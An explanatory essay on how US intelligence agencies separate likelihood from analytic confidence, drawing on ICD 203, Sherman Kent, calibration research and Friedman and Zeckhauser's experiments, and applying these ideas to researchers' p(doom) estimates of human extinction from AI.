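# Likelihood and analytic confidence in estimates of human extinction from AI

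## How intelligence reports state likelihood and confidence

An estimate of an uncertain event can state both likelihood and analytic confidence. Likelihood is the probability that the event will happen, given in words or as a percentage. Analytic confidence is how sound the analyst's basis for that judgment is, and intelligence agencies usually rate it low, moderate or high. American intelligence officers have argued for decades about how to report the two together. The same difficulty affects estimates of human extinction from artificial intelligence, which researchers and executives mostly give as a single percentage without explaining its basis.

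Suppose a hydrologist with a hundred years of river records puts the chance of a flood next year at 10 percent. An engineer also puts the chance that an untried type of dam will fail in its first year at 10 percent, because that number feels about right. One more dry year would hardly change the hydrologist's estimate, but a single laboratory test could change the engineer's to 1 percent or 50 percent. Someone given only the two percentages couldn't tell which was more likely to change with new evidence.

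### The two statements in ICD 203

The US standard for analytic reports is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the present version in January 2015. Under the directive, a report should explain the uncertainty behind each major judgment, specifically how likely the event is and "the analyst's confidence in the basis for this judgment". For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of seven terms, with a range of percentages for each term.

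| Percentage | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 01–05 | almost no chance | remote |
| 05–20 | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45 | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55 | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80 | likely | probable |
| 80–95 | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99 | almost certain | nearly certain |

A 10 percent chance is "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and a report that does mix them needs a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring bands share their boundary values, so 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", but this rarely matters. The scale's lower limit of 1 percent matters more. A disaster with one chance in ten thousand has no band, although for a large enough disaster the difference between that probability and 1 percent could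 determine what a government does.

ICD 203 is less specific about confidence than about likelihood, and it does not define low, moderate or high confidence. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. They should also name the causes of the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in knowledge, and where appropriate the signs that would raise or lower it.

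The National Intelligence Council defines three levels of confidence for National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments for senior officials. Since 2005 the Council has included a text box explaining its terms in these estimates, and *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces it. High confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, or both. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, that it is too fragmentary for solid inferences, or that the analysts have serious concerns about a source. The Council adds that a high-confidence judgment is not a fact and can still be wrong.

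None of the three definitions includes a probability. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has a 50% chance of happening, as anyone would about a fair coin landing heads.

Readers still confuse likelihood with confidence, and ODNI has a drafting rule to prevent this. Reports that use a confidence level "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. In "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", for example, a hurried reader can take "high" to describe the odds of attack. Researchers at the National Intelligence University give an example of separating the two in a paper that ODNI released in 2024, with information up to April 2019. An analyst writes that one invented country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow. In a new sentence, she states that she has moderate confidence in this judgment and gives her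 reasons. The researchers call it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade but that the analyst has low confidence in that judgment. If her sources are so poor, it is hard to see how she can justify odds of 95 percent or more. The two ratings are therefore distinct but not fully independent, and intelligence officers still dispute exactly what confidence measures.

### From Kent's odds table to the 2015 directive

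Intelligence analysts gave attention to likelihood before confidence. In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates approved an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

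Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, told this story in 1964 and set out a remedy, a table of five grades:

- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5

Kent first tried eleven grades of likelihood but gave them up because the intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. He left "possible" off the table because he wanted analysts to reserve it, with no adjective in front of it, for important matters on which they could not give odds. The Council's text box later used "might" in a similar way. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the scheme, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Wark's *The Definition of Some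 Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, at least supported Kent's diagnosis. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but considerable disagreement about other terms. However, the CIA concedes in a later note on Kent's essay that his efforts to quantify did not prevail.

Kent's table also left out how well supported a judgment is, as his own opening example shows. A briefing officer reports that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, because the only aircraft on it are military and the layout matches known bases. He adds that the other side will "probably" extend the runways, a judgment Kent describes as made almost without evidence. The two adverbs give the odds, but the listener can't learn from them that the first judgment rests on photographs and the second on little more than the logic of the situation. Kent's essay doesn't discuss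 confidence, as the National Intelligence University researchers point out. When agencies did speak of confidence in the 1950s, they often meant the margin of error on an estimated number, such as a figure for Soviet production.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried reporting both likelihood and confidence in January 1976. Marchio traces the trial largely to Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who had complained repeatedly about phrases like "it is believed." Two generals who led the agency in those years shared his impatience and asked why analysts could not give percentages if weather forecasters could. In selected reports, DIA analysts gave the likelihood of a judgment as a percentage and their confidence in the source material as a letter (A for high, B for medium, C for low). The agency then surveyed 750 readers and got 128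 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages, but they showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July 1976, DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main report series.

About 17 percent of readers replied to the survey, so it is weak evidence of what the rest wanted. The respondents' reason was that percentages increased their trust in the information and in DIA's judgment. Several analysts in the trial had a related worry, that a percentage might suggest a precision that neither the data nor an analyst's hunch could justify. The letters were the part of the scheme that might have corrected that impression, but DIA dropped them. The percentages lasted at least until August 1977, and probably for about two years more in some form. Marchio attributes the lapse mainly to the departure of the officials who had pushed for the practice.

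"Confidence" remained a loosely used term. In 1984 an interagency committee on weapons and space systems produced a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched likelihood terms with ranges of probability. Estimates in the early 2000s used confidence levels more often but still didn't define them.

The published *Key Judgments* (2002) of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction list selected conclusions by level of confidence. US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, that it was continuing and in some areas expanding its weapons programs, and that it could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough fissile material. They had moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use weapons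 of mass destruction, whether he would mount clandestine attacks on the United States, and whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qa'ida. The United States went to war in 2003 and searched for the weapons but did not find them.

A false judgment does not by itself prove that its confidence level was wrong, since even high confidence leaves room for error. The more serious fault was in the basis for that confidence. In the same document, the agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs, and readers had no definition of high confidence to help them reconcile it with that admission. The list also mixed the scales for likelihood and confidence. Its moderate-confidence entry includes the word "likely", so readers have to guess how the two ratings combine. Its low-confidence entries give no likelihood, only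 subjects on which the analysts did not trust their own assessments. In March 2005, a presidential commission criticized analysts for not adequately stating the basis for their most critical judgments or the assumptions behind them.

By then Congress had passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, in response to this estimate and to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 1019 of the act required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly "express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments", a phrase that does not separate likelihood from confidence. The Council's text box followed in 2005, and the first version of ICD 203 in 2007. That version required analysts to state and explain their level of confidence, but ODNI again left the levels undefined, and agencies defined them differently. According to the university researchers, most agencies used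 the Council's three levels, and all gave most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception, so "moderate confidence" did not necessarily mean the same thing from one agency to another.

After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013. He defined probability as the likelihood that an event will occur, and analytic confidence as the degree of conviction in the judgment, which reflects mainly how far the analyst trusts the sources. He directed the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to put the two in separate statements, but let other offices choose whether to use confidence levels. In January 2015, ODNI added this separation and the seven-band scale to ICD 203.

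That is still the rule. ODNI has since amended the directive twice, once to change the role of the official who hears complaints about analytic standards and once to require annual training, but it kept the 2015 wording of the scale and the same-sentence rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of public directives, showed no successor in July 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that new DIA guidance still directs analysts to ICD 203.

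In practice, the university researchers found that most reports seemed to default to "moderate", and if so, the rating tells readers little. A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, but it fits with the long record of guidance that agencies issued and then had to revise. He proposes cutting the framework's seven bands to four.

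### p(doom)

People who discuss the dangers of AI use the shorthand p(doom) for likelihood, after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean literal human extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Most give a number or a range without a confidence level. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to found modern AI, is a partial exception. He has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In the terms of ICD 203, his range is a likelihood within the "very unlikely" band, and his remark about guessing expresses low confidence.

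## What analytic confidence measures

Hinton's remark about guessing could mean that he has little evidence about AI and extinction, that he thinks equally informed people could defend very different numbers, or that he expects his own number to change as he learns more. An intelligence agency could label all of these "low confidence". In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that a single label hides information that decision makers need. They divide confidence into the reliability of available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information.

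Friedman and Zeckhauser object that the intelligence agencies' guidance lists factors without saying why each one matters or how to combine them. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council both tell analysts to consider how many sources they have. But one decisive source can support a sound judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can support a conviction. The number of sources is a proxy for something more basic, which Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state instead.

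All three components start from second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability the available evidence supports. An analyst can give some credibility to every probability from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of an event at 10 percent. Anna gives nearly all her credibility to probabilities between 8 and 12 percent. Ben thinks there are nine chances in ten that the right probability is 1 percent and one chance in ten that it is 91 percent, which also averages out at 10 percent. They give the same likelihood but would describe their uncertainty very differently.

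### Three components of confidence

Reliability of available evidence is the extent to which a judgment comes from knowledge of the case at hand rather than from the analyst's starting assumptions. Most writers on intelligence mean this when they talk about confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose quantifying it by comparing the analyst's second-order uncertainty with what it would have been if she had begun by giving every hypothesis equal credibility. The closer the two are, the more her judgment depends on the evidence rather than on what she assumed at the start.

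Estimates of different probabilities can be equally reliable. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two, a diamond one in four, and an ace one in thirteen, and the reasoning behind all three is equally good. Two analysts can also give the same probability with different reliability. One might give a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning an election because a rigorous study found the race to be even. Another might give 50 percent because she hasn't looked at the race and has no reason to favour either side.

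The proposed measure has a weakness because there is more than one way to start out uninformed. Someone who gives equal credibility to every probability of extinction from 0 to 100 percent starts, in effect, at 50 percent. Someone who lists a hundred possible futures, only one of which ends in extinction, and gives them equal credibility starts at 1 percent. Strong evidence would bring their estimates close together, but when the evidence is weak, the estimates stay far apart and the measured reliability depends partly on which starting point is used as the standard.

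Range of reasonable opinion is the width of the set of answers that an analyst considers plausible. It comes from the spread of her second-order uncertainty, so Anna's range is narrow and Ben's is wide. More evidence usually narrows the range, but it doesn't have to. Climate scientists estimate the chance of a given rise in sea level from detailed simulations that leave little room for personal assumptions, yet teams with different models or data can reach substantially different answers. A person can also have a narrow range with almost no evidence, if her prior belief is so strong that she sees no room for disagreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already asks its authors to separately describe the quality of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement.

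Responsiveness to new information is how far the analyst expects her estimate to move if she studies the question further. Confidence is higher when she expects less movement. Formally, she would give a probability distribution over the estimates she might hold at some future date. A coin already tossed but hidden under a hand and a coin to be tossed next year each have a 50 percent chance of showing heads. Looking under the hand would move the first estimate to 0 or 100 percent, while no amount of study is likely to move the second.

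Unlike reliability and range, responsiveness depends on practical matters such as time and money. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate is highly speculative, and reasonable people will disagree widely, so most analysts would call their confidence low. But further study is unlikely to change anyone's view much before a decision is due, and in that respect the estimate is about as firm as it will get. An official deciding whether to wait for a better estimate needs to know this, and she can't learn it from a percentage or a "low confidence" label.

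Friedman and Zeckhauser do not claim that their list is complete, but they defend it by pointing out that it follows the steps of Bayesian reasoning. A person starts with a prior belief, reaches a current belief after seeing some evidence, and revises it when more arrives. Reliability concerns the influence of the prior, range concerns the current belief, and responsiveness concerns the revision.

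### Calibration, confidence intervals and certainty

Researchers also use "confidence" in other ways that are easy to mix up with the analyst's sense of how sound her basis is.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30 percent of the events she puts at 30 percent take place. Checking this requires many judgments with known outcomes, whereas an analyst states her confidence in a single judgment before anyone knows the outcome. Good calibration and knowledge of the subject can each occur without the other. Suppose each question in a quiz has two opposite versions, and a coin toss decides which one a player sees. A player who answers "50 percent" every time will be well calibrated, since about half the statements she sees are true, but she has no basis for any of her answers. Another player may have read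 widely on every subject and still be badly calibrated because she overrates what she has read, so stated confidence itself needs checking. Expertise can even have negative value if it induces unwarranted confidence, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology.

A statistical confidence interval is a range calculated from data under a particular model. A poll of a thousand voters might give a candidate 48 percent, plus or minus three points. That margin covers random sampling error but not the possibility that the pollster reached an unrepresentative group of voters, which an analyst rating her confidence in the poll would also have to consider. For this reason, Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against treating a model's output as an objective measure of how ambiguous a question is.

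Certainty is also different from analytic confidence. A juror may feel sure that a defendant is guilty because of gossip or a stereotype. He puts the probability of guilt close to 100 percent, but courts exclude hearsay because people can become that certain without reliable evidence.

Intelligence agencies have confused these meanings in their own reports. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examines the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program. The estimate defined likelihood and confidence separately, but its key judgments used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment. For example, the agencies assessed "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons program by mid-2007. A reader could not tell whether the chance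 that it had was 20 percent or 60 percent. The drafters seem to have used confidence levels for past events and likelihood terms for predictions, although a past event can be just as uncertain as a future one.

### Two experiments on the components

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran one experiment to test whether decision makers pay attention to the three components and another to test whether analysts can tell them apart. If either answer were no, the components would have little practical use.

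In August 2016 they surveyed 223 national security officials on a mid-career course at the National War College in Washington. Most were American military officers, 32 percent were civilians and 12 percent were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88 percent, which is high for a survey of officials. Each official read about three proposed operations:

- a raid to rescue hostages, with a 60 or 75 percent chance that they were in the compound
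- a drone strike, with an 80 or 95 percent chance that the target was a senior terrorist
- restrictions on air travel, with a 10 or 25 percent chance that a reported plot was real

The researchers chose one of the two probabilities at random. They also varied, independently, whether the analysts had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether their assessment could change substantially with more investigation. The officials then rated their agreement with four statements on seven-point scales. The supporting information for *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* gives the average effect of each change, in points on those scales.

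| Change in the description | Approve the operation | Gather more information first | Acting is ethically problematic | Acting is hard to defend publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| A large amount of reliable evidence instead of little | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement instead of significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
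| Assessment unlikely to change instead of likely to | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

All but three of these effects are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The exceptions are the effect of reliable evidence on approval, which narrowly misses that threshold, and the two small effects of responsiveness on ethics and public defence. In this survey, raising the chance of success from 60 to 75 percent increased approval by 0.82 points. Each component had a smaller effect on its own, but the effects of favourable reports on all three add up to 0.91 points, slightly more than the effect of probability.

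The officials also used the components for somewhat different purposes. Responsiveness had by far its largest effect on willingness to wait, as Friedman and Zeckhauser had predicted. Disagreement among analysts also had its largest effect on willingness to wait, although they had expected it to matter most for ethics and politics. When the analysts said their assessment could change, the average rating for gathering more information was above 5 whether or not they disagreed. When the assessment was unlikely to change, disagreement raised the average from 4.31 to 5.01. Many officials apparently wanted to delay as long as the analysts disagreed, even if delay was unlikely to settle the disagreement.

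These numbers are a poor guide to what officials would do in a real crisis, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge. A one-page scenario leaves out the pressures and competing signals of a real decision, and the respondents had no stake in the result. The strength of the wording was also arbitrary. "Little" evidence sounds worse than "some" evidence, so a different choice would have produced a different effect. The experiment can show that people react to each component, but not how much weight they would give it in practice.

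The survey also doesn't show why respondents reacted as they did. An official who reads that analysts put the chance at 75 percent but have little reliable evidence may privately lower the estimate to 60 percent. His support for the raid then falls because he has changed the probability, but the drop appears in the survey as an effect of reliability. The scenarios also used disagreement within a team to represent the range of reasonable opinion, which is a rough substitute. Analysts with the same training can agree on an answer that outsiders would find highly debatable.

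For the second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person answered ten of twenty questions about current politics, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election. For each question, they gave a probability and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could substantially change their own.

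Respondents gave the same rating to all three components (reliability, range and responsiveness) only 17 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.27 between reliability and range, 0.34 between reliability and responsiveness, and 0.53 between range and responsiveness. Careless clicking could also produce low correlations, so the researchers checked whether particular questions drew distinctive ratings across respondents. After they adjusted for the other two ratings and for how far each estimate was from 50 percent, 65 percent of the differences between questions were statistically significant, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

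When asked about Clinton's chances in the election, for example, respondents thought their information was unusually good and their views unusually unlikely to change, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. On average they gave her a 64 percent chance of winning, and she lost, though one result can't show that they were badly calibrated. There is more reason to doubt their assessment of their evidence. Across all twenty questions they rated the reliability of their information at 3.4 out of 5, although they spent less than an hour a day on average following political news. The experiment shows that untrained people can distinguish the components of analytic confidence, but not that they rate them accurately.

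### The objections from the National Intelligence University

In a paper released by ODNI, National Intelligence University researchers were much less hopeful about confidence levels. They doubted that more guidance would be enough and offered four options: reinforce the existing system, refine it, replace it, or leave it alone. One analyst they quote thought the problem was trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales." Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme would refine the system by using four scales, one for likelihood and three for confidence.

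The researchers' more basic objection is that the same factors determine both ratings. A well-placed source makes an analyst think an invasion more likely and also makes her more confident in that judgment, so it is unclear what the second rating adds. The online experiment gives this some support. After adjusting for the other ratings, people who were completely certain of an answer rated their evidence about one point higher, on the five-point scale, than people who answered 50 percent. However, the two ratings can overlap without measuring the same thing. New evidence can move a probability towards 50 percent while making it much better supported, as when a careful poll shows that an apparent favourite is level with her opponent.

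The Sylvania example remains, along with their claim that pairing "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical. If they are right, low confidence should rule out any probability close to 0 or 100 percent, including a very low p(doom).

An extreme probability can make sense alongside low confidence when low confidence means a lack of case-specific evidence. A doctor who has run no tests and knows nothing else about a patient can still tell her that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease, because hardly anyone has it. Similarly, in 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was obviously part of a weapons program, but that he could offer this judgment only with low confidence because his analysts could not find the program's other parts.

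The researchers have a much stronger case when low confidence means a wide range of reasonable opinion. Suppose that an analyst's overall probability is the average of all the candidate answers, weighted by how credible she finds each one. This is the normal Bayesian practice, although some decision theorists reject it. Suppose also that she puts p(doom) at 0.1 percent but admits that experts are divided, and gives a 5 percent chance that the right answer is 10 percent. That possibility alone adds 0.5 percentage points (5 percent of 10 percent) to her average, so her stated figure of 0.1 percent is too low, whatever she thinks about the other answers.

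In general, the credibility she can give to answers of 10 percent or more is at most her overall probability divided by 10 percent:

credibility of "10 percent or more" ≤ p(doom) ÷ 0.10

Someone whose p(doom) is 0.1 percent can give at most a 1 percent chance that the right answer is 10 percent or higher. If her p(doom) is one in ten thousand, that limit falls to one in a thousand. So a person who gives a tiny p(doom) must be almost sure that everyone who gives 10 percent or more has misread the evidence. She can hold that view, but not while also saying that the question is wide open. Similarly, someone who puts p(doom) at 99 percent can give at most a 2 percent chance that the right answer is 50 percent or lower.

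Responsiveness to new information has a similar limit. If an analyst updates consistently, the average of the estimates she might hold later must equal her current one, because otherwise she should change it today. A person with a p(doom) of 1 percent can therefore expect at most a 5 percent chance that further study will raise it to 20 percent or higher. Her estimate can fall by only one point but could rise by as many as 99. When confidence in a very low estimate is low, the main risk is therefore that the estimate is too low, and a small chance of a large increase can account for most of its value.

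"Nonsensical" is too strong as a general verdict, but it is close to right for one common meaning of low confidence. The doctor could do without tests because she had records of how often the disease occurs in other people. Someone with little direct evidence about advanced AI can likewise justify a very low p(doom), but only if she has a general reason of comparable strength. If she only feels that extinction is far-fetched, her low confidence should lead her to raise her estimate.

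### Overconfidence among national security officials

None of this shows whether experts' probabilities are accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) is the largest public study of how well national security officials judge uncertainty. It surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries, who were studying at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

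The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they were certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. They did have real knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores.

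Some officials answered in the verbal terms that US intelligence agencies recommend, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. A lack of practice with numbers therefore does not explain the overconfidence. Officials were, if anything, more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, although Friedman could not ensure that the two sets of questions were equally hard.

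He also found that officials tended to believe whatever statement the survey presented. For 280 questions, he asked some officials about a statement and others about its opposite, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or the reverse. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. Questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction also present just one outcome, so researchers could check for the same bias by asking a random half of respondents for the chance that it will not.

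Friedman gave a random subset of officials about two minutes of training, in the form of a chart showing earlier groups' overconfidence. Officials who saw it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

The main limitation is that these were quick answers to a questionnaire. Professional analysts take more time, consult colleagues and go through review, and their results can differ considerably. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes in which 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. His own data are evidence about officials' first impressions. They also contain only probabilities, so they can't be used to test whether judgments that an agency labels "high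 confidence" are more accurate than those it labels "low confidence".

P(doom) resembles the quick answers more than the reviewed reports, since many people give it on the spot in an interview or a survey. But correcting it with Friedman's figures would be a mistake. He advises officials who think an outcome unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40 percent than to 10. That is reasonable for his questions, because in the paired ones exactly one of the two statements was true. But applying his advice to every proposed way for the world to end would make each one nearly as likely as not. Calibration research gives good reason to distrust certainty about AI in either direction, but it can't establish the probability of an event that has never happened.

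### How readers interpret confidence levels

Even a careful confidence rating can mislead readers who take it for a probability. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) describes two experiments in which participants translated verbal terms into numbers. The first had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second had 624. In principle, a lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities a reader has in mind without moving its centre. The confidence terms moved the centre more than they changed the width. Both analysts and laypeople treated confidence partly as probability.

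This is consistent with the concern that officials in the War College experiment may have treated the probability as lower when they read that the evidence was thin. It also suggests that ODNI's rule against putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence addresses only part of the problem, because readers may still confuse the two when they appear in separate sentences.

In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) tested whether better formatting would help people understand likelihood terms and confidence levels. Participants read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations, gave numerical estimates, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw only the verbal terms, while others also saw a table of the percentages those terms stood for. In some versions of the table, the ranges widened as confidence fell. The numbers helped people understand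 the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels. Participants given a low-confidence report did not reliably give wider ranges, nor did they adjust their decisions as the rating warranted.

Telling readers where the analyst's uncertainty came from worked better, though not consistently. Duke tried this in two experiments, and in the later one, with 510 participants, approval of the operation followed the confidence level more closely. The War College officials had likewise responded to short descriptions of the evidence, the disagreement and the prospects for learning more, without any low, moderate or high rating. On this evidence, someone who gives a p(doom) of 10 percent should be wary of adding only "with low confidence", because some readers will take the phrase as a comment on how likely extinction is and adjust the 10 percent. They would be less likely to make this mistake if a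 sentence explained what the estimate is based on, how much informed people disagree with it and what could change it.

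## What an AI extinction estimate says about likelihood

A likelihood has a definite meaning only when it is given with an event, a deadline and any conditions it depends on. The hydrologist's 10 percent was the chance of a flood next year, and the only detail missing was how high the water must rise to count as a flood. People often leave out at least one of these details when they give a p(doom) of 10 percent, so two people can give the same number while expecting quite different things.

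In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers stated their views around the same time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the first three in the table below, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports the fourth.

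| Researcher | Event | Deadline | Condition | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | human extinction | within a decade | none stated | more than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | human extinction | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | human extinction | within three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
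| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | none stated | "meaningful risk" |

Nobody can rank these four people from most to least pessimistic. Williams's 70 percent applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that neither will happen, his overall probability could be as low as 35 percent, which is below Irving's 50 percent. But Irving gave no deadline, so his estimate may include an extinction centuries from now. Christiano gave no number, and people could survive the event he described.

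### Extinction, disempowerment and collapse

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes extinction as "literally everyone on the planet dying". Extinction differs from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control over their future, and from civilizational collapse, after which survivors might rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and any collapse from which humanity could not recover.

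Academic papers define p(doom) differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says it typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses it for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability of extinction by the same date, and it can be much higher. For example, someone who puts the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent might put extinction alone at 9 percent or at 1 percent.

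Lists of famous people's estimates hide this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven, from under 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, though it warns that the definition of doom varies. It gives 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Axios describes that figure as his chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which could be much milder than extinction. LeCun told Axios that any guess is a wild one but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Turning that comparison into a percentage requires knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

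"Catastrophic" can also mean something far smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so the damage from one very bad hurricane would be enough. Although the 10 percent figure looks familiar, these results provide almost no information about the likelihood of extinction.

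### Deadlines and conditions

It is easy to change an estimate's deadline by accident. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports that Hubinger gave a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction "within the next decade", but the summary at the top has "this decade" instead. In September 2026, that change shortened the period from ten years to about four.

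Two people who both estimate a 10 percent chance of extinction could disagree widely about the risk if they mean different periods. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk is the same every year. A 10 percent chance over ten years is then about 1 percent a year, and the total would reach 54 percent by 2100 if that continued. A 10 percent chance by 2100 is only about 0.14 percent a year, or 1.4 percent over the next decade. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, since many researchers expect it to rise as AI overtakes human abilities.

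Geoffrey Hinton's latest statement is more precise than the 10 to 20 percent people usually quote, because it makes the event and the deadline clear. He told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, so his confidence seems as low as before.

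Setting a deadline also partly addresses an objection from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. If people are still alive in late 2036, we will know that Hubinger's event did not happen, although that alone won't show whether his probability was too high. Irving's event has no deadline, so no one could ever say that it had failed to happen.

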